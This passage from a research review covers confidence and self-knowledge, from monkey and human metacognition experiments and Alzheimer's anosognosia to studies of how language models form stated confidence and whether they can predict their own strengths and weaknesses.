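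The monkeys in Hampton's experiment chose with nothing on the screen to judge, which might seem to favour Proust. Carruthers reasonably replies that a strong memory can make the test attractive without the monkey monitoring that memory. Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, concedes that associative learning and other non-introspective mechanisms can explain many of the published results.

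The best evidence for Proust's view comes from monkeys' mistakes. Beran and Friedlein, in *Monkey Judgments of Memory*, describe an experiment in which monkeys bet more on their memory of pictures that were easier to see, although these pictures were no easier to remember. If the bets reflected only how strong the memory was, ease of seeing should have made no difference. The monkeys seem to have relied on a cue about their own processing, which misled them. A defender of Carruthers could answer that ease of seeing is just another property of the picture that affects a monkey's behaviour. Hampton (2019) now holds that some monkey metacognition appears to involve introspection of private mental states.

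Carruthers and Proust disagree about whether the monkey monitors its memory, but neither account requires it to estimate how good it is at memory tests, so their disagreement matters little for separating confidence from competence. Even Shea and Heyes, who suggest in *Metamemory as evidence of animal consciousness* that at least one of Hampton's macaques could predict its own success, describe a prediction about one test.

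However, the experiments weren't designed to look for a competence model, so they don't show that monkeys lack one. The monkeys could attempt a task or take a safe reward, but they never chose between two tasks. A monkey offered a memory test and a motion test might well pick the one it usually does better on.

### How people form general estimates

Rouault and colleagues gave people this kind of choice. In their first experiment, 29 people working online judged which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots. Each block of 24 trials mixed two tasks, marked by different colours. Each task was either easy or difficult, and came with or without feedback on whether each answer was right. At the end of the block, people picked the task they thought they had done better on, knowing that their bonus would depend on their performance at it. They also rated their ability at both tasks. The next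 block used two new colours.

People got 85% right on the easy tasks and 67% on the difficult ones, and feedback made no detectable difference to either figure. But they rated their own performance lower on tasks without feedback, and picked those tasks less often.

| Tasks in the block | Task picked more often | Lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and difficult, both with feedback | Easy | 31 |
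| Easy and difficult, both without feedback | Easy | 28 |
| Easy without feedback, difficult with feedback | Difficult | 28 |

The top two rows show that people could tell which task they were better at almost as well without feedback as with it. They had built a small but useful profile of their abilities from their own sense of how they were doing. The bottom row shows that their estimates of their own level fell without feedback, by enough to make them bet on the task they were worse at.

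Rouault and colleagues think the result is unlikely to be explained entirely by a preference for gambling on a task people knew more about, because the ratings also fell and no money depended on them. In two further experiments, people strongly preferred the task with feedback when both tasks were easy, but only slightly when both were difficult, although feedback provides the same amount of information in both cases.

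The second experiment, with 29 new people, varied the length of the blocks from 2 to 10 trials per task. When neither task had feedback, longer blocks didn't make people detectably better at picking the easy task. Their picks also tracked random variation in their own accuracy, so they weren't just noticing which dots were harder to tell apart.

The third experiment tested the link with confidence directly by having 46 people rate their confidence on every trial, without feedback. They averaged 80% confidence on correct answers and 72% on wrong ones. The difference in average confidence between two tasks predicted which one a person would pick, and adding accuracy and speed did not detectably improve this prediction. People whose confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones were also somewhat more likely to pick the easy task (a correlation of 0.35).

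To explain these results, Rouault and colleagues proposed a learning model with two levels. The lower level processes the dots and produces a choice and a confidence. The upper level keeps a range of possible values for the person's accuracy on each task and updates it after every trial. If there is feedback, the update treats the trial as a definite success or failure; otherwise it uses the confidence from the lower level. A confidence of 80% indicates only a probable success, so the range narrows more slowly. At the end of the block, the model compares the two ranges and picks a task.

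In simulations, the model rated easy tasks above difficult ones and tasks with feedback above tasks without it, as people did. But people favoured tasks with feedback even more than the model predicted, so something else must also lower their estimates when they get no feedback. Each person made only 12 to 30 picks, too few to test the model against similar models.

If the two-level model is roughly right, the brain should represent both kinds of estimate. Rouault and Fleming scanned 41 people during a similar task without feedback and analysed brain data from 39 of them. To avoid interrupting learning with confidence ratings on every trial, they had each person rate their confidence in a separate session afterwards. They worked out how those ratings depended on accuracy, speed and difficulty, and used this to infer confidence in the scanner.

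Activity in two regions on the midline of the brain, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the precuneus, rose with confidence, and more steeply for the task the person later rejected. These regions therefore seem to combine information about single judgements and the task as a whole. The ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to reward, was more active for the task the person later picked, whatever their confidence on the trial. People whose ventral striatum activity differed more between the two tasks were better at picking the easier one (correlations of about 0.46).

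This is the closest thing to a separate competence signal in these studies, but the evidence is limited. The researchers inferred people's confidence, so "whatever their confidence" is true only if the inference was right. People also expected to earn more from the task they thought they were better at, so activity in a reward region might have reflected the money. Brain scans also can't show whether changing the activity would change the choice.

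### When confidence and self-belief disagree

People who are more confident on single trials also tend to think better of themselves in general, but the relationship is weak. *Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory* (Seow, Fleming and Hauser, 2025) reports six measures from 327 people. The narrowest was average confidence over 150 trials. The others were estimates of the total score before and after the task, ratings of one's memory or perception compared with other people's, and questionnaires on self-esteem and self-efficacy (the belief that one can cope with what comes up). Average confidence correlated with the other five at only 0.13 to 0.33, so it accounted for 2% to 11% of the variation in each.

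Unreliable measurement of confidence can't explain such low figures, because people's average confidence on one half of the trials correlated at 0.99 with their average on the other half. Some of the gap comes from asking people different questions. A person may be sure of her answers about dots and still believe that most people would do better. The task also adjusted the difficulty to keep everyone at about 71% correct, so differences in confidence reflected how people felt about their performance more than how good they were. The same caution applies to *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias*, in which 3,410 people's ratings of their own performance over whole rounds barely correlated with their accuracy (0.03).

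The two abilities involved in confidence also differ in how widely they apply. *A hierarchy of metacognitive capacities* (Bavard, McWilliams and colleagues, 2025) found that people who were overconfident about their memory were usually overconfident about their perception too, with a correlation of 0.69. It found no detectable correlation between how well people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones in memory and how well it did so in perception, but with 52 people the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. Seow and colleagues found much the same in a larger sample. People seem to carry a general level of confidence from task to task, so their confidence in a single answer doesn't depend only on the evidence for it.

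Katyal, Huys and colleagues (2025), in *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence*, studied how general estimates go wrong. They ran two experiments, with 230 and 278 people, using a game about sorting berries and remembering fruit. In some blocks, an "auditor" occasionally told people whether they had been right. The feedback was always accurate, but it came mostly after correct answers in some of these blocks and mostly after mistakes in others.

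This selective feedback greatly changed people's estimates of how well they had done over the block, while their accuracy stayed the same. The researchers detected no change in confidence on individual trials in the first experiment, and only a small one in the second. So feedback can raise or lower a person's general estimate while hardly changing their confidence in single answers. The separation didn't last, however. Feedback on the berry task slightly changed people's confidence at the start of the next block, which was a memory task with no feedback.

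Katyal and colleagues then compared people with more and fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression. Those with more symptoms were less confident both on single trials and overall. High-confidence trials also raised their overall estimates less than they raised other people's, while feedback affected both groups about equally. Someone with many symptoms might therefore be sure of most of her answers and still think she had done poorly, although she would believe an auditor who told her she had done well.

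Katyal and colleagues tested this explanation against six others. The models that fitted best all included weaker learning from high confidence. The best-scoring model also included a general tendency to give certain ratings, but the fitted tendency was far too small to explain the difference between people, so they preferred the simpler model. The volunteers came from the general population, so the result may not hold for patients with a diagnosis, and it doesn't extend to every disorder. In *Differences in metacognitive functioning between obsessive–compulsive disorder patients and highly compulsive individuals*, confidence on single trials affected patients' general estimates in the same way as it affected healthy people's.

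### The petrified self

People with Alzheimer's disease often don't realise how poor their memory has become. Doctors call unawareness of one's own illness anosognosia. *The Petrified Self 10 Years After* (Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi, 2020) reviews the evidence for one explanation, that patients have stopped updating their view of themselves. A patient may still believe her memory is good because it was good fifteen years ago, when she was last able to revise the belief.

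The explanation relies on a model of how people normally learn about their failings. Suppose a woman forgets an appointment. The event enters her memory, and a comparison process checks it against her stored beliefs about herself, including the belief that she never forgets appointments. The mismatch makes her aware of the lapse and updates those beliefs. With a petrified self, she notices the lapse at the time, but her stored beliefs don't change. In a different kind of anosognosia, the comparison process is faulty and she never notices the lapse.

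In one study in the review, patients estimated their performance more accurately after taking a memory test than before it, but an hour later their estimates were as inaccurate as before the test. In another study, training improved patients' memory and their judgements about it, but they still overestimated how well they would do.

An estimate made after a test concerns the whole test, so this result doesn't show that patients can judge their individual answers. It therefore isn't a clear case of sound confidence in single answers alongside an outdated model of one's own competence. The results are less favourable when patients were asked about individual answers. In two such studies described by Lenzoni and colleagues, patients judged single items poorly but predicted their performance on the whole task fairly well, which is the opposite pattern.

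Bastin, Giacomelli and colleagues (2021), in *Anosognosia in Mild Cognitive Impairment*, note that most studies of this type find impaired monitoring in Alzheimer's disease. Their experiment followed 44 people with mild memory problems for up to four years, during which 23 developed the disease. At the start, everyone studied 20 pairs of words, then tried to recall the second word of each pair from the first and predicted whether they would recognise it among five options. For words they couldn't recall, the 23 people who later developed Alzheimer's made predictions that were too optimistic and no better than chance. None of the groups had difficulty predicting what they would recognise when the questions tested general knowledge instead of newly learned pairs.

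The contrast fits the idea that confidence comes from the evidence behind an answer. Old knowledge still leaves traces that a patient can use to judge whether she knows something, but a recently studied word pair may leave too little evidence for that judgment. If so, the disease damages both the confidence and the self-belief for related reasons, at least for new memories.

Only a narrower version of the petrified self claim remains, and the study with the hour's delay supports it well. Patients can notice how they have just done and still not update their competence model, because they soon forget what they noticed. They still have a competence model, but they go back to an old one.

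### What this implies for engineered systems

Artificial networks can reproduce the animals' behaviour. *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks* describes a small network that learned the monkeys' moving-dot task from reward alone. The sure bet earned 0.7 times the reward for a correct answer, so the best policy was to take it whenever the chance of being right was below 70%. The researchers couldn't train the network on examples of when to take the bet, because the right decision depended on the network's own evidence on that trial as well as the difficulty of the dots. *A recurrent neural network framework for flexible and adaptive decision making* reports another network that took the sure bet more often when the motion was weak or brief, as monkeys do.

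Together with the rats, these networks are good evidence that a system can have useful confidence in single answers without a profile of its abilities, since they do only one kind of task and have no others to compare it with. For the same reason, they can't show whether this is true of a system that answers questions on law, chemistry and cookery. Such a system may need many conversions from evidence to probability, just as it may need many temperatures. If some part of it could compare those conversions, it would have something close to a profile.

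The human cases are weaker evidence that one can exist without the other than they first appear. Anxious people have overly pessimistic models of their own competence, and patients with Alzheimer's have outdated ones, but both groups still have such models. Similarly, if an engineer removed an AI system's long-term memory, the system might still rely on whatever picture of its abilities it had acquired earlier. We also can't infer much about an artificial network from where the brain keeps its signals. A network could learn to compute confidence and competence with the same parts, or never learn to compute one of them.

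People also readily form general estimates of their own ability. The volunteers in Rouault and colleagues' second experiment needed only a few trials, two coloured labels and the prospect of a bonus to start working out which task they were better at, without feedback. A system with calibrated confidence, a memory and a reason to choose between tasks would have similar things to work with, so its designers couldn't assume that it would judge only single answers.

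## Where does a language model's confidence in an answer come from, and is it about the model itself?

The rats that sorted odours could take their confidence from the same reading that decided their choice. Language models have something similar in the probability they give to every word they might write next. Researchers can also measure a model's confidence in at least four other ways, and the results often disagree. These signals seem mostly to reflect how hard a question is for any model, though on factual questions a small part seems specific to the model that answers.

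### Five ways to obtain a confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running it picks one. If the historian's question about Tordesillas is multiple choice and 1494 is option B, the probability of "B" can serve as the confidence. If the model instead writes the year as "14" with probability 0.9 and then "94" with probability 0.8, the probability of the whole answer is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. This takes almost no extra computation, but it measures the probability of one wording, not of the date itself. If the model splits its probability between "1494" and "in 1494", each wording gets a lower probability than the date they both give.

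Repeated sampling avoids this problem. A researcher asks the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how many answers agree. If the model gives 1494 seven times, 1495 twice and 1492 once, its confidence is 0.7. A refinement called semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

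Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0. Either way, obtaining the confidence costs several times as much as answering the question.

A method that takes less computation is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability of the token "True". Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used this measure, P(True), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly, a measure they called P(IK), for "I know". They found that large models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Many later methods build on the idea that a model has useful information about its own correctness.

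A probe predicts whether a model's answer will be right from the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes, rather than from its written output. To train one, a researcher records the activations while the model reads thousands of questions, then uses the marked answers to teach the probe which activations go with right answers.

The simplest way to get a model's confidence in an answer is to ask it for a number, as in the first section's prompts. This works even when a developer keeps the model's token probabilities and activations private.

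### How the methods compare

No method is best in every case. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how confident three open models were, in advance, that they could answer questions from seven sets. They also had each model answer every question 100 times to estimate its real chance of success. The table gives the average squared gap between confidence and success rate on the trivia questions in TriviaQA, so a lower number is better. P(True) here is the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether it could answer the question.

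| Model | Random numbers | Stated number | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The confidence numbers Olmo stated were no better than random ones. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest of the three models, the stated numbers were close to the probe on TriviaQA and better than it on five of the other six sets. The probes had an advantage because the researchers trained them on marked answers. When they also used marked answers to correct the stated numbers, gpt-oss-20b's score on TriviaQA fell to 0.08, which was better than its probe's score.

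Two papers from autumn 2026 reached opposite conclusions about agreement between samples. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three confidence signals on the same 842 questions, using small Qwen2.5 models. Agreement among ten answers had a resolution of 0.064, twice that of stated confidence (0.032), and a probe had a resolution of 0.052. Stated confidence had the lower calibration error, mainly because it stayed close to the models' overall accuracy.

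Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found the reverse with two newer models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. On 99 trivia questions, the confidence that the models stated with their answers had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94, while agreement between each answer and three further answers had AUROCs of only 0.77 and 0.79. These figures are imprecise because each model made only eight or nine mistakes, and three further answers give a coarser measure than ten. But repeated mistakes clearly contributed to agreement's lower AUROCs, since DeepSeek gave the same wrong answer in all three further attempts for four of its nine mistakes.

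*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier papers reached different conclusions about whether stated confidence is better than token probabilities. It shows that which one ranks higher can depend on how the comparison is measured, even when the answers stay the same.

A model's stated confidence also varies with how it is requested. Ghosh and colleagues asked for it in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five phrases from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. A right answer in the third version earned one point and a wrong answer lost two, so answering was the better choice only when confidence was above 67%. Correlations between the three versions ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. The models gave a number of 90 or more 87% of the time, but passed on over a quarter of those questions. Rewording the request had a smaller effect on the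 stronger models that Meyer and colleagues tested, moving their confidence in a fixed answer by 4 to 8 percentage points on average.

### How a model arrives at a stated number

A model might compute its confidence only when asked, or routinely after every answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these possibilities, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose internals are open to researchers. Their prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and then a place for a confidence rating. The model processes tokens in order, so what it computes at the line break can't depend on anything later in the prompt.

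The researchers copied the activations at the line break from a question where the model had low confidence into one where it had high confidence. The model's stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed. Copying in the other direction raised it. The same swap one token later had no such effect.

They also prevented the token where the model gives its rating from drawing on particular earlier tokens. Cutting it off from the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than cutting it off from an irrelevant token. Cutting it off from the line break after the answer changed about 21%. The model therefore seems to form a confidence estimate just after the answer, store it, and retrieve it when giving a rating.

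The stored signal is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Interventions at the point where the model begins its answer did not change the rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, separately from producing the answer. The model differs from the rats in this respect. But it could evaluate how well "1494" fits a question about Tordesillas without referring to its own abilities.

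A model's stated confidence doesn't always reflect its internal information about whether an answer is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes stated confidence as systematically uninformative, even where a measure based on token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better.

### Familiar names and famous subjects

A model can draw on whether it recognises the subject of a question before it has an answer to evaluate. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many simpler features, and found features that indicate whether the model can recall facts about a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. By adjusting these features, they could make a model decline questions about familiar names or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. The features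 came from the model before it was trained as a chat assistant, which suggests that this training gave an existing mechanism a new use.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) refers to a related account from 2025, in which a model declines to answer by default and features for recognised names suppress that default. The model would then make things up when the suppression goes wrong, for example when it recognises the name but can't recall the fact. That would fit the finding in *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* that partial or outdated memories make models much more overconfident than complete ignorance does.

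Whether a model recognises a name depends on the model, since another may never have encountered it. But nearly every model recognises famous names, so recognition may mostly reflect fame. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tested this with 200 questions, half about subjects with very many Wikipedia page views and half about subjects with very few. Eight models rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after reading a document that gave a false answer.

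The models tended to rate their confidence 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, confidence was unrelated to page views (a correlation of −0.005) and only weakly related to whether the model had known the fact beforehand (0.13, or about 2% of the variation). GPT-4o's confidence was more closely related to fame than to knowledge (0.31 against 0.21), while Claude Sonnet 4.6's was related to both about equally (0.38 and 0.39). The false document may have affected the ratings, so they may not match the confidence a model would give in ordinary use.

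A subject's fame is a sensible cue for confidence, because models answer questions about famous subjects more accurately. A person who had never used a particular model could use the same cue to guess which questions it would get right.

Probes may depend on similar cues. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's ten answers to a question would vary a lot. On factual questions, the probes often succeeded using the network's earliest layers. But in 9 of 11 cases, a simple classifier that saw only which words the question contained did about as well as the early-layer probe. The probes' early success is therefore poor evidence that those layers had drawn on the model's stored knowledge.

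### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

If a model's confidence draws on its private information, the model should predict its own success better than outsiders can. Confidence measured before the model answers tests this better than confidence measured afterwards because, as Yang and colleagues also argue, anyone can judge a written answer without knowing anything about the model that wrote it.

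Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. When the models could see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models, which the researchers attributed to Qwen knowing more of the material. When the models saw only the questions, they were about equally good at predicting either model's correctness. In one comparison, Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%.

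These figures are limited evidence because Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right. A predictor that always predicted success would do about as well, and a small private advantage could easily go unnoticed. However, the researchers found similar results with other models and without training.

Training on records of past answers helped a model judge whether an answer was correct more than being the model that gave the answer. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on answers from eight models, each marked right or wrong. It predicted correctness for all eight better than versions trained on a single model's record, by 2.2 percentage points on average. Its confidences for the larger Qwen3-32B were also better calibrated than that model's own token probabilities, with a calibration error of 0.029 against 0.073, though it had not been trained on any of that model's answers. They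 conclude that estimating correctness is a skill that carries over between models and is learned from past successes and failures.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) suspected that tests of this kind could hide private knowledge. For Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, they trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. Across all the questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so any private information in Gemma's activations about whether Gemma will succeed will usually predict whether Llama will too.

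The researchers therefore trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only on those that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes using a model's own activations now did better than probes using the other model's activations in all nine combinations of model and dataset. This advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew from about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, as it would if it came from looking up a fact. On maths questions there was no advantage, and on one set of school arithmetic problems the other model's activations usually did better.

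The advantage on factual questions is real but small, closing about 5% of the gap between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the reported figures imply an AUROC of about 0.53 from its own activations and 0.50 from the best outside ones, so neither was much better than chance on these questions. The test also favours a model's own activations, because another model's private information misleads the probe on exactly the questions where the two models differ. This objection has limited force, however, because it assumes that models have private information.

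### Twenty models and one scale of difficulty

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether models' reports about themselves contain private information. They use "individuated metacognition" to mean an ability to judge whether one can answer a particular question, without attempting it, that draws on more than a signal all models share. They asked 20 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to say yes or no to whether they could solve questions from six benchmarks on facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming. One benchmark, SQuAD, pairs each question with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. The researchers removed the passage and asked whether the model could answer without it.

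Moran and Whiting first examined how many different rankings of question difficulty there were among the 20 models. Suppose two models rank 100 questions from easiest to hardest in the same order, but one answers yes to the easiest 40 and the other to the easiest 70. They disagree on 30 questions only because their cut-offs differ, yet an ordinary correlation between their answers would be 0.53. Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which allows for the different cut-offs and would be 1 in this case.

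Factor analysis works out how many separate rankings are needed to explain these correlations between every pair of models. If every model had its own sense of what it could do, many would be needed. On SQuAD, one ranking accounted for about 55% of the variation, and most of the others were no stronger than in randomly shuffled data. The results were less clear-cut for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and for a set of legal tasks, which each needed three or four rankings. The data from the maths and programming benchmarks didn't fit the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

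On factual questions, the models differed mainly in where they put their cut-off for answering yes. The cut-off was partly a general trait, as it is in people, since models that answered yes more often on one benchmark tended to do so on others (a typical correlation of 0.5). But it wasn't a good estimate of a model's ability, because how often a model answered yes had little to do with how often it was right.

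The shared ranking was an imperfect guide to difficulty. On SQuAD, it had a correlation of 0.59 with the models' results. When Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which nearly all models reported the same confidence or had the same result, the correlation fell to 0.23. The models agreed about which questions looked hard, but these were often not the questions that separated strong models from weak ones.

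The remaining variation in confidence could still have reflected self-knowledge, so Moran and Whiting compared the models in pairs. They looked at questions where two models, such as Claude and Gemini, made different predictions about whether they could answer correctly. If the predictions reflected some insight into each model's own strengths, the model that predicted success should do better on those questions. The correlation used to test this, which ranges from −1 to 1, averaged 0.037 across all pairs on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems.

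Even these small values may not reflect insight into particular questions. If the stronger of two models also answers yes more often, it will tend to be right where they disagree just because it is stronger. Among models of similar accuracy, the link vanished on every benchmark but one.

The exception was a set of competition maths problems, where the average was 0.072. The link came almost entirely from pairs in which only one model was a reasoning model, trained to write out long chains of thought before replying. There was no significant link between two reasoning models or between two non-reasoning models. When asked whether they could solve a problem, reasoning models often solved it in their chain of thought and reported how it went, so their answers expressed confidence after the fact.

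*Beyond Calibration* supports this reading. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its confidence on maths problems without attempting them, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. When it rated its confidence after answering, its AUROC was 0.79. On trivia questions, answering first raised the AUROC only from 0.66 to 0.70.

Moran and Whiting also tested whether a model's confidence is the best guide to its own success. They put each question to a model 20 times, took the share of yes answers as its confidence, and compared this with the average of all the models' answers. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the average had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for the model's own confidence. The model's own confidence did better in only one of seven such comparisons, by 0.002.

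The paper's title claims somewhat more than this evidence supports. A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish 55% confidence from 95%, so it could miss a weak private signal. A model may also have information that doesn't affect its answer. In the same paper, a simple classifier counted features such as "maybe" and "wait" in the text a model wrote while judging its confidence. On three of the six benchmarks, the classifier predicted success better than the model's own yes or no. The small advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found in activations could likewise exist without affecting the model's reports. The two papers suggest that models contain a little private information about whether they will recall a fact, and that almost none of it shows in their answers about themselves.

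### Handing questions to a teammate

Asking a model about itself may not be the best way to test its self-knowledge. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) instead looked at what models do, an approach borrowed from the animal experiments. In his Delegate Game, a model sees a difficult question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, whose results on earlier questions it has already seen. The aim is to get as many right as possible as a team. A model with accurate confidence should keep the questions it would get right and delegate the rest.

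Models could also delegate whatever looks difficult. To allow for this, Ackerman controlled for the question's length and topic, its difficulty for people where known, and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get it right. After these controls, many of the 17 models' decisions still correlated positively with whether they had answered the question correctly in an earlier test, but the correlation was never above 0.3. Correctness is only a rough measure of confidence, so he also used how widely a model had spread its probability over the options. This predicted delegation better, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. More recent models generally did better on both measures.

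The models also relied on how hard a question looked, often at least as much as on their own uncertainty, and sometimes wrongly. Several were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only the team led by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than the better of its two players would have alone, by 5.4 points on a set of science questions and 8.6 on a set of factual ones.

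In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model sees a question it has answered before, is told that its answer was wrong, and has to give a different one. It doesn't see the old answer, so it has to work out what it would have said. Many models changed their answers more often than they did when told only that the earlier response had been lost. Some might have done this by answering more randomly or picking implausible options. Ackerman could rule this out on both of the question sets he analysed only for three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. At best, models changed their answers about half as often as they should have.

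These results are the strongest behavioural evidence in this debate that models use information about their own state. They conflict less with Moran and Whiting's results than the papers' titles suggest. Ackerman's controls mostly capture how hard a question looks, or how hard it is for people. Some questions are hard for language models in general without looking hard, and a model that delegated those would seem to have insight into itself. A stricter version of the Delegate Game would also control for how other models did on each question, as Moran and Whiting's comparisons do. Until someone runs that version, difficulty shared across models could still explain part of the correlation.

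A model can also play the Delegate Game optimally without estimating its own level or profile. The best strategy is to delegate whenever its confidence in an answer is lower than the teammate's accuracy, so it needs only an estimate of the teammate's level and a confidence for the question at hand.

### How much confidence can do without self-knowledge

Suppose a system knows how difficult each question is for models in general, and the only thing specific to the system is a single number for its strength. The Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing, combines the two:

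odds of being right = strength / difficulty

For a system with a strength of 4, a question of difficulty 1 gives odds of 4 to 1, or a confidence of 80%. Difficulties of 4 and 16 give 50% and 20%. A system with a strength of 8 would have confidences of 89%, 67% and 33% on the same questions.

If the formula holds and the three difficulties are equally common, the weaker system is perfectly calibrated and its AUROC is 0.77. No model's own confidence scored that high in Moran and Whiting's comparison with the average. A user who checked only the answers with confidence below 50% would check a third of the answers and catch over half of the mistakes. Yet all the information in these confidences comes from the questions, except for one number. The system doesn't need to be able to consult that number when choosing tasks, because the number could be built into the conversion from difficulty to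 confidence, as the error of the rat's nose is.

Real models fall short of this because their shared estimate of difficulty is imperfect and their cut-offs don't match their accuracy. Engineers can use answers marked right or wrong to correct the cut-off, just as they fit a temperature, without giving the model any information.

Such a correction can't account for a model's unusual weaknesses. Suppose a model's training data happened to contain little about Portugal and Spain. Most models correctly date the Treaty of Tordesillas, so a confidence based on shared difficulty might be 80% for questions like it, while this model gets only half of them right. Pairs of models in Ashuach and colleagues' experiments had the same result on about 80% of factual questions, so shared difficulty will often be a good guide. But it fails on questions where one model differs from the rest, which is where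 a profile would be useful.

The private information that researchers have found so far isn't a profile of the model's general competence either. It consists of signals about particular items, such as a feature that responds to an unfamiliar name or a weak trace of a date. A model could use both to lower its confidence in one answer about Tordesillas without having any estimate of how well it answers questions about Iberian history.

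## Do AI models know in general what they are good and bad at?

AI models mostly don't know what they are good and bad at, at least not in a form they can state. When researchers ask a model how well it will do on some kind of task, it usually overestimates, and it can hardly predict which of two kinds of task it will do worse on. There is some evidence, though, that a model's token probabilities while it answers questions contain information about its strengths and weaknesses.

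### Predictions before starting

The most thorough test used vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested 27 open models and six proprietary ones on 12,855 questions of 13 kinds, such as counting objects, reading text in photographs and solving maths problems from a diagram. Before a model answered any questions, the researchers described one kind in a sentence, showed two examples with their images, and asked what percentage of 100 new questions of that kind the model would get right. They worded this request in three ways and averaged the replies. They scored the predictions on only 11 of the 13 kinds, because scores on the other two didn't give a reliable ranking of the models.

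The open models predicted an average score of 84% and got 72%. Of the 26 that followed the answer format, 23 were too optimistic. The strongest proprietary models were too pessimistic. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 12 points higher than it predicted, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 18 points higher. Asking models for their confidence instead might be a worse way to measure how capable they are. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared models of different sizes on the same tasks and found that self-ratings of ability, understanding and effort varied more with size than self-ratings of confidence did.

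A model can predict its overall accuracy well and still misjudge which kinds of task it is good at. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% accuracy overall and scored 87%. But it gave its lowest prediction for finding small details in large images, where it scored 94%, one of its best results. Its overall prediction was close because its overestimates on some kinds of task offset its underestimates on others.

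Kim and Moon therefore compared the kinds in pairs. A model was right about a pair if it did worse on the kind with the lower prediction, and pairs with a bigger gap in accuracy counted for more. The open models were right for 52% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. More accurate models were no better at this than less accurate ones. Ordering the kinds by the other models' average accuracy was right for 94% of pairs, and no open model matched that.

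The 94% measures how much there was to know, and a model couldn't be expected to reach it without access to the other models' results. The 52% depends on the examples in the prompt, and four other sets of examples gave 58% to 68%. When Kim and Moon asked about "a typical vision-language model" instead, the replies identified the kind that the model itself found harder in 59% of pairs. So the models know a little about what is hard for systems like them, but don't apply it to themselves.

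When asked directly which of two kinds they would do better on, models chose correctly only 42% of the time, partly because they tended to name whichever kind came first. Claude Haiku 5.5's numerical predictions were right for 85% of pairs, compared with an average of 70% for the other models, but its direct choices were right for only 49%. If it could consult a profile of its strengths and weaknesses, its answers to both questions should have put the kinds in much the same order.

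Kim and Moon ran these tests with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, then repeated them for two open models with reasoning on. With reasoning on, both models predicted more accurately how well they would do. Qwen3.8-27B had first predicted 91% and got 84%; with reasoning it predicted 85% and got 87%. Its score on pairs rose from 21% to 56%, which is still close to chance, and Gemma-4-31B's rose from 64% to 78%.

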